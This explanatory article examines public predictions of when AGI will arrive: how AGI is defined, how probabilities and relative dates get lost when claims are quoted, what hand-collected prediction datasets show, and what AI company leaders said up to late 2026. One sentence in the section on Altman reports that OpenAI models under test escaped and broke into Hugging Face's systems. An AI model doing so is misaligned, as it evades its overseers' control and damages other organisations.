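# Public claims about when artificial general intelligence will arrive: how they are collected and what they show

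## What a timeline claim contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. A timeline claim is a public statement about when AGI or a similar milestone will or may arrive. Company heads, government officials, legislators and forecasters often make such claims. Most are one sentence long, and most of the problems with them come from what they leave out.

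### Which AGI?

People who predict when AGI will arrive don't agree on what it is. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about jobs, and a system could meet it while failing at many of them.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses a different test. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a machine that can do the kinds of mental task that people typically manage. This definition doesn't depend on economic value, and it compares the machine with an ordinary person rather than a professional. Legg would first want the machine to pass a very broad set of tests. He would then want people to search for an ordinary task at which it still fails, and he would call it AGI only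 if they found none.

Legg and two colleagues used a different definition in September 2026, when they launched a platform for essays about AGI. Their launch essay describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Those include the capabilities that produced general relativity. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which does what most people can do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He puts full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Anyone who quotes his date for "AGI" without saying which kind he meant can therefore be off by up to six years, even if the date is quoted correctly.

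Definitions of AGI differ in what they require. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, cites a 1997 definition that requires systems to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), sorts the definitions into eight families. One is based on a single ability, automating AI research. Another is based on effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, with no test of ability.

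They also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects the economy. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity. Software spreads much faster than wiring, so the lag may be shorter for AI. But a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

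Some speakers avoid the term "artificial general intelligence". Anthropic's leaders predict when "powerful AI" will arrive, and others give dates for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work.

For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI reached AGI. The phrase in OpenAI's charter, "most economically valuable work", is hard to apply in a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies handled this. Under a 2023 agreement, which the press reported the next year, AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. The charter definition had not changed since at least March 2019, so for a while OpenAI used "AGI" to mean a level of skill in public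 and a level of profit in a contract. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison took the clause to be dead.

### The parts of a claim

A claim needs more than a milestone and a year to be checkable later. The table lists the details a careful collector would record, with the entries for Legg's 2011 claim, one of the best-specified early ones. Legg was answering an interviewer who emailed experts to ask by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence.

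| Field | What it records | Legg's 2011 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Who made the claim | Shane Legg |
| Role | The speaker's position at the time | AI researcher and co-founder of DeepMind, then a young start-up |
| Day | When the speaker made it | 2011 |
| Milestone | The capability, in the speaker's own definition | "Human-level machine intelligence", with no definition |
| Date or range | When it arrives | 2018, 2028 and 2050 |
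| Probability | How likely arrival by then is | 10%, 50% and 90% |
| Conditions | What has to hold | No global catastrophe halts progress |
| Audience | Whom the speaker was addressing | Readers of LessWrong, a blogging site where people discuss AI risk |
| Original source | Where the words first appeared | The published interview |

Legg's milestone is poorly defined. He said in the same interview that "human level" is a rather vague term, and a usable definition has to come from his later statements.

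The source field is also harder to fill in than it looks. TIME dates the estimate of a 50% chance by 2028 to the 2011 interview, but adds that, by Legg's account, he first made the prediction more than two decades ago. He told Patel that he formed the belief around 2001, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Yet in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that his prediction for the previous ten years had been 2025. He arrived at 2028 only later, when he tried to put numbers on his beliefs more systematically.

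### One belief, several dates

Speakers often leave the probability out, and a bare date can then mean quite different things. Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2027, spreads her belief like this:

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Chance it has arrived by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
| 2030 | 8% | 50% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 70% |
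| 2036–2045 | 15% | 85% |
| Later, or never | 15% | |

Her modal date, the single most likely year, is 2028. Her median date, by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, is the end of 2030. Her 10% date is the end of 2027. If F(t) is the chance that AGI has arrived by time t, the median date is the t at which F(t) = 0.5, the 10% date is the t at which F(t) = 0.1, and the modal date is the t at which F rises fastest.

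A forecaster could name 2027, 2028 and 2030 in three interviews in one week without lying or changing her mind. If a newspaper prints only "2028", its readers are unlikely to guess that she thinks AGI will probably not arrive by the end of that year.

The mode comes before the median here because the curve is lopsided. AGI can't arrive in the past, but it can take decades longer than expected. Legg's 2009 forecast was lopsided in the same way. His mode was about 2025, and his expected value (the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probabilities) was 2028. He explained that he hadn't become more pessimistic, and that the probability he gave to the 2030s had raised the average.

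At the end of 2011 he repeated those two figures and described the curve as log-normal, a standard shape with a long tail of late dates. Such a curve, starting from that day, has its median at about 2027. So "2028" was a mean on his blog and a median in the interview, and the two measures differ by roughly a year.

The tails differ by much more. In 2009 he put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036, which leaves at most 10% for anything after 2036. In the interview he put 10% on the years after 2050. The difference may just be an effect of answering a questionnaire by email, but a collector who recorded only "2028" would see no change at all.

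AGIRecord, an anonymous website that scores AI predictions, lists 2018 as Shane Legg's predicted arrival date and counts the prediction as incorrect (*Shane Legg*). But 2018 was the year by which Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving, so even if his forecast was perfectly calibrated, there was a 90% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by then. The entry also includes a quotation that does not appear in the interview it cites.

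His median date is still ahead, and if it passes without AGI, that would not prove much. He told Patel he could imagine someone telling him in 2029 that he was wrong, and that he would reply, "Come on, I said 50% chance." According to Constantin, he thought in September 2026 that it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived.

### "Could", "expect" and "on track"

Many speakers use a verb instead of giving a probability. "Could" is the least informative of these verbs, since "AGI could arrive by 2028" is true whether the chance is 5% or 95%. The Decoder reports Legg's 50% estimate in a headline and first sentence, but a paragraph later it writes that minimal AGI "could arrive" in roughly two years, so anyone who copies only the later sentence loses the probability.

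"Expect" is more ambiguous, because people use it for things they think are nearly certain, for things they think are more likely than not, and for whichever of several outcomes seems most likely. The invented forecaster above could say she expects AGI in 2028 and mean a 20% chance. On the page for his interview with Legg, Patel says he will cover why Legg "expects AGI around 2028". Most people wouldn't use "expects" for the forecast Legg gives in the interview, which is "just a 50% chance". Legg also says he won't be surprised if it doesn't happen by then.

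A speaker who says AGI is "on track" for 2028 is describing the present pace and assuming it will hold, without saying how likely that is. The phrase therefore belongs equally under conditions and probability.

Some claims contain neither a date nor a number. Legg and his co-directors, quoted by Constantin, wrote of the remaining gaps in today's systems that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". It is hard to say when that prediction could be called false.

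A claim can express a probability and a time limit in words. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. The typical trigger it suggests is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This specifies a probability above 50% and a two-year limit, but not who makes the estimate. When a claim uses only "could", the probability field should stay blank, because entering 50% on the basis that it feels about right would be making up data.

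### Dates that move with the speaker

The same phrase from the charter also contains a relative date, "the next two years". The period is counted from the day the statement was made, so readers need to know that day to work out when it ends.

Suppose a speaker says in March 2025 that AGI is "five to ten years" away, which means 2030 to 2035. If he repeats this in March 2026, the range becomes 2031 to 2036. His forecast has slipped by a year, but someone comparing the two quotations would think it had not changed. To keep the original dates, he would have had to say "four to nine years" in 2026.

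A speaker who keeps saying that AGI is the same number of years away may be rounding, or he may have moved his estimate back after a disappointing year. He may also be repeating himself because his beliefs haven't changed. If he thinks that each year AGI hasn't yet arrived brings the same 10% chance of it arriving, his median date is always about six and a half years away. A collector can't tell from the words alone which explanation is right, and can only record each phrase with the calendar year it implies and the date it was said.

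News outlets often make this conversion. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away. The French site 24matins correctly converted this to "2028, or even 2029" in *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), but its headline gave only the earlier year ("as early as 2028"). *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), from an Indian paper, gave only the later end of the range in its headline. Someone who collected only headlines might record these as two forecasts a year apart.

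### What a claim might be evidence of

Once the fields are filled in, a reader still has to decide whether the claim is evidence of what the speaker believes, what the speaker wants, or when AGI will arrive. These can easily differ, because a sincere speaker can be badly wrong and someone who picks a date to please investors can be right by luck.

Legg's estimate is fairly good evidence of what he believed. He told TIME that many people found such talk "completely bonkers" at the time, so he had little approval to gain from it. But he also used the subject to see how people reacted to the idea that AGI might come soon, because he valued being comfortable with ideas far beyond the current state of the art.

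Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises of AGI sustain investment and attention and help the people making them influence regulation, and that they work partly because nobody can check them yet. The paper is theoretical and draws on public statements and documents from AGI's promoters. It gives a reason to ask what a speaker gains from predicting a date, but it can't show that any particular speaker disbelieves the date, since people can sincerely believe claims that benefit their business.

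The best way to judge whether a claimed arrival date is likely to be right is to check how the speaker's earlier claims turned out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. However, this record covers short-range claims about particular capabilities, while AGI is a more distant milestone and much harder to define.

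## Datasets of predictions gathered by hand

Because a single claim can show only what one speaker believed, someone has to collect many claims and put them into a common format to learn whether people who predict AGI tend to place it the same number of years ahead, and whether experts differ from journalists in this.

The first big dataset came from the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards. The institute's Kaj Sotala sorted the predictions, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute converted them into dates. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions look no better than anyone else's.

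### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

In his blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Armstrong wrote that the team listed every AI prediction it could find, including philosophical arguments that computers can't think because they lack bodies. Of the 257 entries, only 95 could be treated as predicting a date for human-level AI, and very few of those gave a year by which it had a 50% chance of arriving.

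Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using these rules:

- If the text gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If it gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If it reported the views of several experts, he took the median expert's date, so a whole survey became one entry.
- If it dated only something below or above human level, such as superintelligence, he left the date as it was. There were few of these, and about as many below as above.

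Phrases like "within thirty years" were harder to convert to a single date. Armstrong read extracts and decided each time whether the author meant a range or an end date. For a text from 1980, the date would be 1995 (the midpoint) if the author meant a range, and 2010 if the author meant an end date.

Armstrong released the data in *AI timeline prediction data*, along with a version that left out his own estimates, and encouraged readers to choose criteria in advance and code it themselves. He also pointed out that the list includes a 2007 prediction of his that AI would arrive in 2207, which he counted as non-expert and no longer stood by. That entry raises the average of the 95 dates by nearly two years, to 2040, but barely changes their median, 2030, so the median is the better figure to use here.

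### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert, meaning that the speaker worked in AI research, software or a related field. The other 33 came from journalists, writers and amateurs. For each prediction, they calculated how many years away the speaker expected AI to be.

Among the experts, 21 of 62 predictions (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 (39%) among the non-experts, a difference of about two predictions. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer this distance. They were more troubled by the similarity between the two groups, because it may mean that experts and amateurs guess in the same way.

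They had expected this from research on expert judgement, which finds that experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback. Predicting AGI is a one-off task on which nobody has yet had feedback. The experts' predictions also differed from each other, often by fifty years.

One popular explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant and late enough that the prediction can't fail during the researcher's career, but this doesn't explain why journalists, who have no career in AI to protect, clustered at least as much. Speakers may also choose twenty because it is a round number. The coding may have added to the cluster, since a coder who reads "within forty years" as a range would record its midpoint, twenty. Speakers could also sincerely keep predicting that AGI is twenty years away if they think it has the same chance of arriving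 in every year that it hasn't yet arrived.

Armstrong and Sotala's harshest comparison used 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The gaps between when these predictions were made and the dates they gave were spread much like those of the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala thought recent predictions might well contain the same errors. In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, explains a flaw in this inference.

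An example with invented numbers shows the flaw. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year predictions and one thirty-year prediction have failed. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. This happens even though people's habits stayed the same, because short predictions fail sooner.

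Failed predictions should therefore look less far ahead, on average, than the collection as a whole. If they look equally far ahead, older speakers probably chose more distant dates than recent ones do, which would mean that the habit of predicting a certain number of years ahead had changed. Fifteen predictions are too few to settle this, but they don't show that today's speakers are repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

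### In time to save the speaker

Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine Wired, proposed another pattern in 2007, the "Maes-Garreau law". According to this idea, people predict that AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the speaker's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years before or after the speaker's expected death. In an earlier analysis in Armstrong's blog post, the count was six of 37 (16%).

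AI Impacts tested the idea differently, by checking whether older people predict AI sooner. If the law held, a 30-year-old would tend to say fifty years and a 70-year-old ten, so age would have a strong negative correlation with the predicted number of years until AI. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero, so the data do not support this stereotype about AI predictions.

### Two dates instead of one

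AI Impacts took that correlation from its own version of the collection, published in 2015 and described in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed survey results, duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI and some data that looked biased. It also removed predictions made by the same person less than ten years apart, and added some that the original search had missed. This left 65 entries. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030.

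AI Impacts then replaced his single date for each statement with up to two. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year by which the statement implies AI is more likely than not to exist. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year at which the statement implies AI is less likely than not to exist.

In the notation used earlier, where F(t) is the chance that AI has arrived by time t, a minimum probable year is a t with F(t) > 0.5, so the speaker's median date can't be later than that. A maximum improbable year is a t with F(t) < 0.5, so the median date must be later. Someone who says AI will arrive in about 2045 gets 2045 for both. Someone who denies that we will have it in 2050 gets a maximum improbable year of 2050 and no minimum probable year, because they haven't said when they do expect it.

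A 1965 statement by the mathematician I. J. Good shows how the two codings can differ. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. Under AI Impacts' rules, that gives a minimum probable year of 2000 and no maximum improbable year. Under Armstrong's rules, the result depends on whether the coder reads "within the twentieth century" as an end date, which gives 2000 (35 years ahead), or as a range from 1965 to 2000, which gives 1982 (17 years ahead and inside the famous cluster).

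AI Impacts' coding keeps more of what the speaker said, but it is easy to misread because the recorded date depends partly on which year the speaker happened to be discussing. For example, a speaker who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minimum probable year of 3000, although he surely expects it much earlier.

Across the collection, the median maximum improbable year was 2033 and the median minimum probable year was 2037. Armstrong's median was 2030 both before and after the deletions, so the later dates come from the new coding rather than the smaller sample. Many statements supply only one of the two dates, so the two medians are drawn from partly different groups of people, and a typical speaker's median date did not necessarily fall between 2033 and 2037.

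### Before and after 2000

AI Impacts found little sign that later predictions put AI a different number of years away than earlier ones did, as they might have if speakers had been learning from events. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it gave was only 0.13. When AI Impacts split the collection at 2000, the share of speakers who expected AI within any given number of years differed between the two periods by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

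Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, though, so the collection shows little about longer trends. Only six date from before 1980. All six put AI less than 30 years ahead, while the median for the whole collection was 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The earliest forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones, but they may not have been typical of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of more than sixty computer scientists, 42% thought adult-level machine intelligence was over fifty years away.

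AI Impacts also grouped speakers by what they worked on. The table gives the median minimum probable year for each group, with the number of speakers in brackets.

| Group | Spoke before 2000 | Spoke in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | None | 2033 (13) |
| Other AI researchers | 1988 (7) | 2051 (16) |
| Futurists | 2031 (8) | 2030 (6) |
| Others | 2036 (3) | 2101 (6) |
| All | 2024 | 2042 |

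The 18-year gap since 2000 between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers is the most useful result here. Armstrong and Sotala had classed both groups as "expert", so their finding that experts resemble amateurs may hide a real disagreement among experts. People who choose to work on AGI presumably think they can make progress on it. However, AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers simply made their predictions earlier in the period.

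In predictions made before 2000, the median date was 1988 for AI researchers and 2031 for futurists. This gap is less interesting than it looks because many of the researchers made their predictions decades earlier than the futurists. The futurists' median date hardly changed between the two periods, so they did not keep predicting AI a fixed number of years away, although six or eight people are too few to establish much.

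### Who ends up in the collection

A collector can record only predictions that were made in public and have survived. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 70% of the individual forecasts collected in one graph came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The sixty-odd entries therefore represent far fewer independent opinions.

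Optimists are more likely to appear in these datasets for two reasons. First, according to AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017), people inclined towards optimism about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this selection shifts experts' dates by decades. Second, among people already in the field, those who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it. Public statements gave dates about a decade earlier than survey answers from similar groups, though the comparison is rough.

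Repeated speakers are another problem. Good made at least four predictions in eleven years:

- In 1959 he guessed twenty years for a "really useful artificial brain", multiplied or divided by one and a half.
- In 1962 he guessed 1978 for an explosive development in science led by machines.
- In 1965 he gave better-than-even odds for the twentieth century.
- In 1970 he predicted an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

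His guesses from 1959, 1962 and 1970 were for 1979, 1978 and 1994, which are 20, 16 and 24 years ahead. A collector who included all three would have three entries from one man in the 16-to-25-year cluster. AI Impacts' ten-year rule would keep at most two of his four predictions.

The data mostly leave out people who thought AI would never arrive. Armstrong notes in a blog post that many people in the early days of computing were willing to call AI impossible, but his graph omits this view because it gives no date. No dated prediction in the data from before the 1990s put AI more than fifty years away. Later sceptics were more likely to say "in a century or two", which was counted as a dated prediction.

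Leaving out people who gave no date makes early opinion look more optimistic than it was and lowers the overall median. With 95 dates, the median is the 48th earliest. If a collector added twenty people who said "never" and ranked them after everyone else, the median would be the 58th earliest. A better collection would include these people and report the share who gave no date.

Some of the most famous entries have questionable sources. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist "in from three to eight years". Armstrong and Sotala cite this as an example of a claim that AI is imminent, but Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article, which also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers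 believed.

### Has the pattern held?

In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues call the 15-to-25-year pattern a persistent bias but leave open whether recent progress has broken it or only shifted it. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047, 24 years away and so still within that range.

This makes the pattern sound better established than it is. They attribute it to "early expert surveys", but the MIRI collection consists mostly of individual statements. By their own figures, the same survey's median in 2022 was about 2060, which was then 38 years away and 13 years later than the 2023 median. A survey published in 2018 gave 2061. The researchers' median moved into the window in 2023, and one survey isn't much evidence of a lasting habit. The pattern fairly describes a few dozen quotations collected up to 2012, but there is no strong reason to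 treat it as a law about how people predict AI.

### Ten thousand predictions from eighteen speakers

More recent tallies look much larger. Dilmegani (2026) advertises an analysis of 10,000 predictions in *AGI/Singularity*, published on the site of the technology research firm AIMultiple. The total combines more than 6,000 participants in 11 surveys, 3,900 predictions from forecasting sites and betting markets, and the views of 18 individual experts. Fewer than one in 500 of these are the kind of public statement that Wang and Potter were looking for.

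This is mostly because one survey yields thousands of answers to the same question, already in the form of dates or probabilities. To collect statements by hand, someone has to find each text, check its source and decide what the speaker meant, and a search covering about sixty years produced only 95 dates. Counting rules also differ, so a survey of 2,778 researchers would be one prediction under Armstrong's rules but 2,778 in a tally like Dilmegani's.

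The pooled surveys also asked different questions. One asked when machines would outperform the median worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks, and another asked about 99% of the tasks people get paid for. Dilmegani plots the individual experts separately from the surveys and markets, which helps because their dates are so different. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia all named dates within about five years of speaking, much sooner than the old cluster.

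Some people still collect statements by hand, as jessicata did in *2025 in AI predictions* for predictions made during 2025. Software can search large bodies of official text, such as parliamentary speeches, but someone still has to decide what each speaker meant.

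## What AI companies and their leaders have said

Company leaders talk about AGI so often that their statements are easy to collect. It is harder to tell whether a chief executive who names a year on a podcast is giving the company's view or just guessing.

The table below gives only a company's name if the company itself issued the statement, and a person's name if that person said it, whatever their job. The last column shows where the words first appeared, which is often not where most people read them. In August 2026, for instance, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told TIME in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026) that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. Four days later, a Chinese technology outlet ran 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), whose headline has Altman "delivering" AGI in four months, although he had described an internal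 system, not a delivery.

| When | Who | What they said | Milestone | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | "could arrive this decade" | Superintelligence | Company blog |
| August 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Could be two to three years away | AI that seems like a well-educated person for an hour | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast |
| April 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | Probably 2025, or within two years | AI smarter than the smartest human | Interview on X |
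| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Two, five or ten years, and within our lifetimes | AGI, undefined | Interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr |
| October 2024 | Amodei | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | Powerful AI | His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| December 2024 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "sooner than most people in the world think" | AGI | DealBook Summit |
| January 2025 | Altman | "confident we know how to build" it | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | His blog |
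| January 2025 | Amodei | Two to three years | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | Remarks at Davos |
| January 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "probably three to five years away" | AGI | Big Technology podcast |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Powerful AI | Company blog |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI | Submission to the White House |
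| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "now in sight" | Superintelligence | Open letter |
| September 2025 | Altman | "very surprised" if it isn't here by 2030 | Models that do things people cannot | Die Welt |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | A goal for 2028 | A fully autonomous AI researcher | Company livestream |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Could be one to two years away, or considerably more | Powerful AI | His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* |
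| Early 2026 | Altman | "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it" | AGI | Forbes profile |
| 26 August 2026 | Altman | By the end of 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | Heath's interview for TIME |
| 26 August 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Already achieved for many tasks | AGI | Earnings call |
| 3 September 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | "Welcome to the AGI era" | AGI | Press briefing |
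| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Wall Street Journal profile |
| 6 December 2026 | Altman | "on the eve of the singularity" | The singularity | a16z podcast |

Three of the companies have provided little information. Musk's xAI and China's DeepSeek are represented only by their founders' statements, and the range given by DeepSeek's Liang, "two, five or ten years", covers almost every forecast in the table. Zuckerberg wrote "in sight" but gave no date. At the time, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was publicly arguing that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would not reach human level by getting bigger.

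### Altman's changing dates

In a January 2025 blog post, Altman claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as "traditionally understood". The sentence was widely quoted as a sign that AGI was close, though it contains no date. Futurism pointed out that "traditionally understood" leaves a lot open, since Altman had once described AGI as a "magic intelligence in the sky". He did give a year for a smaller development, writing that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might "join the workforce" in 2025. Two weeks later, amid rumours that OpenAI had made its breakthrough in secret, he told his fans to lower their expectations, as Fortune (2025) reported.

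Sam Altman was also trying to avoid treating AGI as a yes-or-no question. OpenAI had divided progress towards AGI into five levels, and PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* quotes him as saying that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". The threshold in the headline was a score of 85% on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, and the model had scored 87.5%.

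At the DealBook Summit a month earlier, Altman had said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". Heath, reporting for The Verge, took this as an attempt to lower expectations. If "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way" after AGI, as he put it, then AGI is less transformative than the charter describes, and a company can reach it earlier.

In September 2025, Sam Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if the world had no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). This implies a high probability by a specific year, but for a different milestone from AGI. The milestone is also vague, since chess programs already play at a level that people cannot reach.

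Sam Altman's statements in 2026 are hard to reconcile. He told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, then explained a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" (The Verge, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). In July he said that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people and starts to advance too fast for them to follow, had arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). OpenAI had just disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An expert told Fortune that the breach did not prove Altman's point.

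In December, Sam Altman spoke of being "on the eve" of the singularity, according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Anyone who converted his July and December remarks into dates would record him as placing the singularity in the past in July and in the future in December. He also said on the December podcast that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029.

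The August remark to TIME is the easiest of these to check because it has a deadline. But it concerns an internal system that outsiders can't examine, and the test is whether Altman would call that system AGI.

### Did OpenAI declare AGI?

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight days after the TIME interview. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Reporters disagreed about whom he was speaking for.

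Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and set that claim beside the definition of AGI in the company's charter. But Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, wrote that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI and leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Because he did not confirm a formal declaration, the claim that OpenAI has reached AGI should be attributed to Brockman rather than to the company.

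In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), Brockman says "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", which is cautious even as a personal opinion. He links the new era to computer use, Astra's ability to work through ordinary software as a person would. This is a real advance, but operating a spreadsheet quickly falls well short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

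Altman seems to have found the term less useful. Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, says he had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast a few days before. A bot wrote that blog post, so it is poor evidence for a quotation, though it lists a Guardian article among its sources. Altman did say that week that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", as the International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

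Brockman described the difficulty in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI's founders had expected a moment when everyone would agree AGI had arrived, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". If he is right, many of the forecasts in the table will never clearly come true on any particular day.

### Hassabis's narrowing range

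Hassabis said in October 2026 that he was "updating nearer and nearer". Whether he was depends on where the comparison starts.

In autumn 2024 he said AGI was perhaps ten years away. By January 2025 his estimate was three to five years, or 2028 to 2030. Early in 2026 he again said three to five years, according to the Journal profile that Kanchwala summarises, which by then meant 2029 to 2031. The October 2026 estimate of "two to three years" means late 2028 to late 2029.

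His forecast moved closer during 2026. But compared with January 2025, the early end of his range is now later and the late end is only slightly earlier. Most of his shift towards short timelines happened within a few months around the end of 2024. The record is also inconsistent. Kanchwala notes that other outlets reported longer ranges from him at Davos and at a summit in India in February 2026.

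His milestone is demanding. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This is close to what Legg, his co-founder, calls full AGI, which Legg has estimated will arrive in roughly 2031 to 2034. The two founders therefore seem to differ by several years on when much the same milestone will be reached, and neither date can be treated as Google DeepMind's official one.

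### What Anthropic told the government

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, took an official position, predicting AGI by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt examined the prediction in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025 for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and knew of no other AI company with an official AGI timeline. OpenAI came close that October, when it announced its 2028 goal for an autonomous AI researcher and an earlier target for a research "intern", as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* describes. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented these as internal goals and said the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates.

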